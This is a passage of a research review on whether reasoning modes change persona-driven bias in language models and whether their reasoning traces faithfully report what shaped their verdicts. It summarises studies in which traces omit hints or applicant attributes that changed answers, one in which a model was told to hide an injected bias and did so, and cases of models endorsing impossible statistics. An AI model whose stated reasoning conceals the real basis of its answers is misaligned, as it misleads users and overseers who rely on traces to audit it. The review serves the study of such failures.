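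On average, this size was 0.031 greater in the reasoning models than in the non-reasoning versions from the same family, which is not a reliable increase (p = .157, 95 per cent interval from −0.010 to 0.074). A large overall reduction is also unlikely, because the lower end of the interval is a decrease of only 0.010, while the average size was between 0.24 and 0.29 in three of the four non-reasoning comparison models.

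Only Claude and GPT-5.1 used the same parameters with and without thinking. GPT-5.1's average effect size rose from 0.243 to 0.299 with thinking, but chance could explain the change. Claude showed no reliable change either. For DeepSeek and Qwen, Kraishan had to compare separate models.

Thinking could also raise measured bias slightly by making a model's answers more variable, even if the detail has no more influence than before. The measure averages the absolute value of s, so random differences in either direction count as bias. If a detail had no effect but answers varied with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the scale, the average absolute value of s would still be about 0.07 with ten answers to each version.

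Within each model, bias did not reliably shrink as the model used more reasoning tokens. Claude provides the best test because its reasoning ranged from nothing to several hundred tokens. Its average bias changed by 0.003 for each doubling in length, an amount indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's bias increased significantly with length in one analysis but not in another, and its reasoning had only two distinct levels, too few to show the effect of length. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so longer reasoning could have a different effect.

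Anchoring remained in every model, with an average score of 0.163. Instructing the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered the score in all five anchoring scenarios, but by an average of only 0.015, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). If that result holds, a specific instruction about the irrelevant detail may work better than more reasoning.

#### Biases that ran the other way

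Most of the other biases ran in the opposite direction from those of people. The clearest example was framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss. The average framing score was −0.336, meaning the wording shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's. In Claude and GPT-5.1, scores became slightly more negative as reasoning increased.

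Something similar could happen with a partisan persona. Reasoning might lead a model to guard against the persona's likely bias and then judge headlines that favour the persona's party too strictly, pushing the congruence gap below zero. If the gap went from 10 points to −10, reporting only the change would make this look like a large correction, even though the persona would still be distorting the model's verdicts as much as before.

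### Comparing the studies

The results don't follow one pattern, partly because the studies measured different things.

| Study | What varied | Assigned persona | Result with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Thinking on or off in Gemma 4; separate models for Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 | Yes, real survey participants | Accuracy almost unchanged; correlation higher in two of three models |
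| Amin and colleagues | Reasoning on or off in the same models | No, the models estimated a group's opinion | Average error often larger |
| Pate and colleagues | Separate models; a request for reasoning in five of them | Only in one additional test | No closer match to people |
| *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | Thinking on or off, or minimal or low, in the same models | No, the identities belonged to people in the cases | Inconsistency lower in three models, unchanged in two |
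| Kraishan | Thinking on or off in two models; separate models in two families; token limits | No | No reliable change |

The survey results suggest that reasoning can strengthen the influence of a detailed persona, and reasoning is also known to help models solve problems with checkable answers. In a test with partisan headlines, both effects could occur at once and mask each other. In this example, s is again the strength of the evidence and b the influence of the persona. All the values are invented.

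| Setting | s | b | Accuracy without a persona | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| Thinking on, persona's influence unchanged | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 92% | 82% | 11 points |
| Thinking on, persona's influence doubled | 2 | 1 | 88% | 95% | 73% | 22 points |

Thinking doubles both the model's response to the evidence and the persona's influence, but the gap is almost the same in the first and last rows. A researcher could detect the first change by testing the model without a persona in both settings, where accuracy rises from 73 to 88 per cent. The persona's greater influence would show in the odds ratio between congruent and incongruent items, which rises from 2.7 to 7.4. The researcher would also need to keep the temperature the same and record the reasoning tokens for each persona, in case the model reasons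 longer about headlines its persona would dislike.

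## Whether reasoning traces rationalize the assigned identity

A model generates a reasoning trace in the same way as any other text, and the trace may leave out whatever influenced the verdict that follows, even though it can look like an explanation of that verdict.

### Three meanings of fluent rationalization

The claim that more capable models "rationalize more fluently" can mean three things. Suppose a smaller and a larger model both play a conservative voter and judge a true headline that conservatives would find unwelcome. The larger model might call the headline false more often. It might call it false equally often but argue for that verdict better. Or its trace might no longer mention politics, so a reader couldn't tell that the persona had influenced the verdict.

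| Claim | What would measure it |
|---|---|
| The conclusion shifts more | The change in the congruence gap from one model to the other |
| The justification is more convincing | Ratings by readers who don't know the persona, the model or the correct verdict |
| The trace hides what moved the answer | Among verdicts that change when the persona is added, the share of traces that don't give the persona as a reason |

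A reasoning trace may lead to a biased verdict even when the persona's influence is stated openly, as in a trace containing "as a conservative, I don't trust this newspaper".

Most research on personas has measured models' conclusions. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues assigned eight personas to models to test whether the models reason selectively toward conclusions that fit the assigned identity. They report that the models do, but a shifted conclusion doesn't show how good the justification was or what the reasoning trace left out.

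### Irrelevant details in a murder investigation

In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) looked at models' reasoning as well as their conclusions. They added details of gender, race or personal relationships to neutrally worded murder mysteries and measured how stable the models' reasoning remained. They call these details personas, but the details describe people in the case, not the model.

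The added details influenced every model. Models often wrote that a detail was irrelevant to the judgment even though it had affected their conclusion. The details also changed much of the reasoning when models still reached the right conclusion, which a test of conclusions alone would miss.

The largest model was the most stable, but several smaller models were more stable than much larger ones. This fits the view that size has no general effect, although the result concerns identities in the case.

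Relationships, especially hostile ones, disrupted the reasoning more than race or gender did. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid identity bias but have neglected relationship bias. Another, simpler explanation is that a grudge against the victim is a possible motive for murder, so a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake, unless the scenario has already ruled that motive out.

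### The same words under different personas

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* assigned the identity to the model itself. Three models played 21 personas, such as a left-wing person or a Muslim, and labelled 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. They also listed the words in each post that led to the label. Their instructions were to think step by step in character and never break character.

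The researchers measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, as with Cohen's kappa. The table shows the results for the political personas.

| Model | Agreement on the label | Agreement on the words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.66 |

In Mistral and Qwen3, political personas often gave different labels but picked out much the same words. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because the one for labels accounts for their order of severity. Even so, the researchers conclude that a persona prompt does little to change how these models reason.

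The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a list of words leaves out the reasoning that connects them to a label. One post called it "amazing" that white South Africans still manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes. GPT-OSS labelled it offensive as a left-wing persona, normal as a right-wing one and hate speech as a highly educated one. In all three traces, the model picked out the word "white" and noted that the post might be mocking. The personas disagreed about how serious mockery has to be before it counts as offensive or hateful.

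On average, traces were also longer for right-wing personas than for left-wing ones in GPT-OSS (283 words against 215) and Qwen3 (421 against 330), but slightly shorter in Mistral.

In the left-wing trace from the swimming costume example, the model openly considers what a left-wing person would be sensitive to. This is unsurprising, because the prompt asked it to reason in character. A model that is only told "you are a conservative voter" and then asked whether a headline is true has less reason to mention its assigned politics.

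*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a similar pattern without personas. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question in two conditions, the reasoning in one was still 96 per cent as similar to the reasoning in the other as when the answers matched. Usually only the final statement of what the answer was based on differed. GPT-4o was the exception, as its reasoning changed along with its answer. Similar reasoning under two personas is therefore weak evidence that the persona did not affect the answer.

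These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. In the murder cases, the reasoning sometimes changed while the conclusion stayed the same, and in the hate-speech task, the label often changed while the chosen words stayed much the same. A study that measures only the reasoning or only the answer can therefore miss the effect of an identity.

### Cues that the trace leaves out

A trace is faithful if it includes the factors that influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of unfaithful traces in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, which changed the models' answers but weren't mentioned in the step-by-step explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models with reasoning training. When a hint had changed the answer,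 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both results and extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 exam questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, a judge model read the trace and decided whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

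The traces acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases overall, with a range from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint mattered as much as the model:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
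| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged the first two hints, which apply social pressure, least often. A persona is arguably more like those hints than like a leaked answer, because it also sets an expectation about what the model will say. This suggests that models would rarely acknowledge personas, but Young did not test any.

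#### Faithfulness and model size

Size was a poor predictor of faithfulness. The number of parameters a model uses for each word accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size, but QwQ acknowledged the hint 56 per cent of the time and OLMo 81 per cent. The closest comparison by size within a family is between that OLMo model and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which come from different releases. The larger model acknowledged the hint more often, as the 7B model did so 57 per cent of the time.

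Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the rate covers only questions on which the hint changed the answer, and those questions differ from model to model. Hints changed the answer in 20 per cent of attempts for the least susceptible model and 45 per cent for the most susceptible. If hints change a larger model's answers only on questions that are very difficult for it, its traces may differ for that reason alone.

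#### What counts as an acknowledgement

The results also depend heavily on how researchers define acknowledgement. With a second method, which began with a keyword search, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor's opinion, while the judge assessed whether the trace relied on it. A trace that mentions a detail but calls it irrelevant, as many did in the murder cases, would pass the keyword search but should fail the judge's test.

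The results also depend on whether researchers examine the trace or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its answers. People who see only the final answer may therefore get no sign of what influenced it, even when the influence is explicit in the trace.

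#### One debt ratio, two descriptions

A reasoning trace can also omit an identity that was not presented as a hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about job, loan and university applications. It varied one attribute of the applicant at a time, such as gender or religion, rather than assigning an identity to the model. It counted an attribute as a hidden bias if varying it reliably changed the model's approval rate but the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the decisions that changed.

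Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. It rejected one and approved the other of two applications that differed only in the applicant's religion. In the trace for the rejection, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. In the trace for the approval, it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither trace gave religion as a reason. Of all the decisions that changed with religion, only 12.4 per cent had traces that gave religion as a reason.

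This looks like the kind of rationalization that the amplification view predicts, but a single pair can't prove it. The model answered each version of an application only once, so some borderline decisions may have changed by chance. In those cases, a trace that doesn't mention religion is accurate. The 12.4 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often traces omit religion's influence, although chance is very unlikely to explain the overall 3.7-point difference.

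The comparison by size is inconclusive here as well. Across the three tasks, Gemma 3 showed six hidden biases at 12 billion parameters and five at 27 billion. The method doesn't flag exactly the same biases every time it is run on the same model, so a difference of one means little.

To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues used the system prompt to give the larger Gemma model a bias and told it either to state the bias in its reasoning or to hide it. The method identified 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 openly stated ones. A model can therefore follow a biased instruction without revealing it in the trace, at least when told to hide it, which an ordinary persona prompt does not do.

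#### Whether reasoning training makes traces more honest

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but still far from perfectly faithful. On this evidence, reasoning training makes a trace less likely to omit an influence.

Arcuschin and colleagues found no such improvement on loan applications when they compared QwQ-32B, which has reasoning training, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't. Their filter for openly cited attributes removed 97.0 per cent of the candidate attributes for QwQ and 97.2 per cent for Qwen2.5. They found the same number of hidden biases in each model, though not the same ones. Reasoning training may help a model report an obvious hint but not a subtle preference. An assigned persona is hard to classify as either, because the instruction is obvious but its effect on a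 particular verdict may not be.

### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

A reasoning trace is a rationalization in the strict sense only if something other than the reasoning determined the verdict. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, offer indirect evidence that this can happen, though their models had no assigned identity.

In one task, a model read a workplace discussion about what share of a company's customers stay with it. An analyst estimated 75 per cent from 2,400 accounts, with a margin of error running from 74.97 to 75.03 per cent. That precision is impossible, because a sample of this size would give a range of about 73.3 to 76.7 per cent. When the six models reviewed the claim on its own, each identified the problem at least 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested how much the analyst influenced a model's estimate when three other sources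 disagreed:

influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the others. If the others average 46 per cent and the model answers 65, the influence is 19/29, or about 0.66. For Claude Opus 4.5, influence averaged 0.68 across three topics when the analyst's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible.

Models sometimes flagged the problem but still endorsed the analyst. In the customer task, 12 to 29 per cent of traces questioned the impossible figure, depending on the model, and 48 to 77 per cent of those still endorsed the analyst. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the range suspicious and then gave the analyst's work "significant weight". This resembles the steered chain of thought that Leibo and colleagues imagine, except that no identity steered the reasoning.

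#### The same blind spot with thinking on and off

The researchers also compared four models with thinking on and off. In both settings, impossible statistics had almost the same influence as valid ones, with a difference of no more than 0.03. (In another set of results in the paper, the difference for Sonnet 4.5 is 0.08.) The models therefore made this mistake whether or not they wrote a reasoning trace.

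This is consistent with the model forming its judgment before the trace, but doesn't prove that it did. A model could make the mistake immediately when thinking is off, and make it independently within the trace when thinking is on. The researchers' analysis of internal activity has the same limit, because they examined Qwen3 32B before it had reasoned. They conclude that this early activity is enough to produce the mistake, but leave open whether it also drives the answer after a long trace.

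Thinking also changed some of the estimates, which it wouldn't do if the trace only justified an answer the model had already reached. In Qwen3, a plausible description of the analyst's method added 0.11 to the analyst's influence without thinking and 0.24 with it, mainly because thinking reduced the influence of a claim presented without a method.

Reasoning training had a similarly mixed effect. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo 3 at several stages of post-training. The model became better at spotting analysis that sounded wrong, but hardly any better at checking the numbers. Between the first stage and the end of reinforcement learning, the gap in influence between a suitable method and irrelevant technical jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

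#### Changing the trace

A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed parts of the reasoning in several models. On film reviews that mixed praise and criticism, this changed 28 to 35 per cent of answers for DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B. For MiniMax-M2.5, it changed at least 66 per cent of answers on every task. Some models therefore depend on their written reasoning much more than others.

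A cue can also make a model's answer depend less on its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that adding a cue that suggested an answer sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that mattered to the result, even on questions where the model would have given that answer anyway. The model resisted the cue on only five of 100 questions, and on those about as many steps mattered as without the cue.

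If a persona works like such a cue, the steps in a trace should affect the model's answer less when it plays a partisan than when it has no persona. Researchers could test this by using the same headlines in both conditions and removing steps from the traces. A congruence gap that stays the same with thinking on and off isn't enough to show whether a persona works this way.

### How convincing the justifications are

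None of these studies had readers rate persona-driven justifications without knowing which model wrote them, so they can't show whether larger models defend an identity more convincingly.

Such a test would need to separate skill at defending an identity from skill at writing in general. Researchers could have a small and a large model argue for wrong verdicts, both under a persona that favours the verdict and with a prompt that simply asks for that side. Suppose readers rate how convincing the arguments are, and the small model scores 3.5 out of 7 with the persona and 3.4 without it, while the large model scores 5.0 and 4.9. The persona adds only 0.1 for each model, so the larger model would be better at arguing for any wrong verdict, whether or not it suited an assigned identity.

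The readers should come from both parties, because people may accept a weak argument if they already agree with its conclusion. Language models would be cheaper raters but risky, since the models in the source-evaluation study gave impossible statistics nearly as much credit as valid ones.
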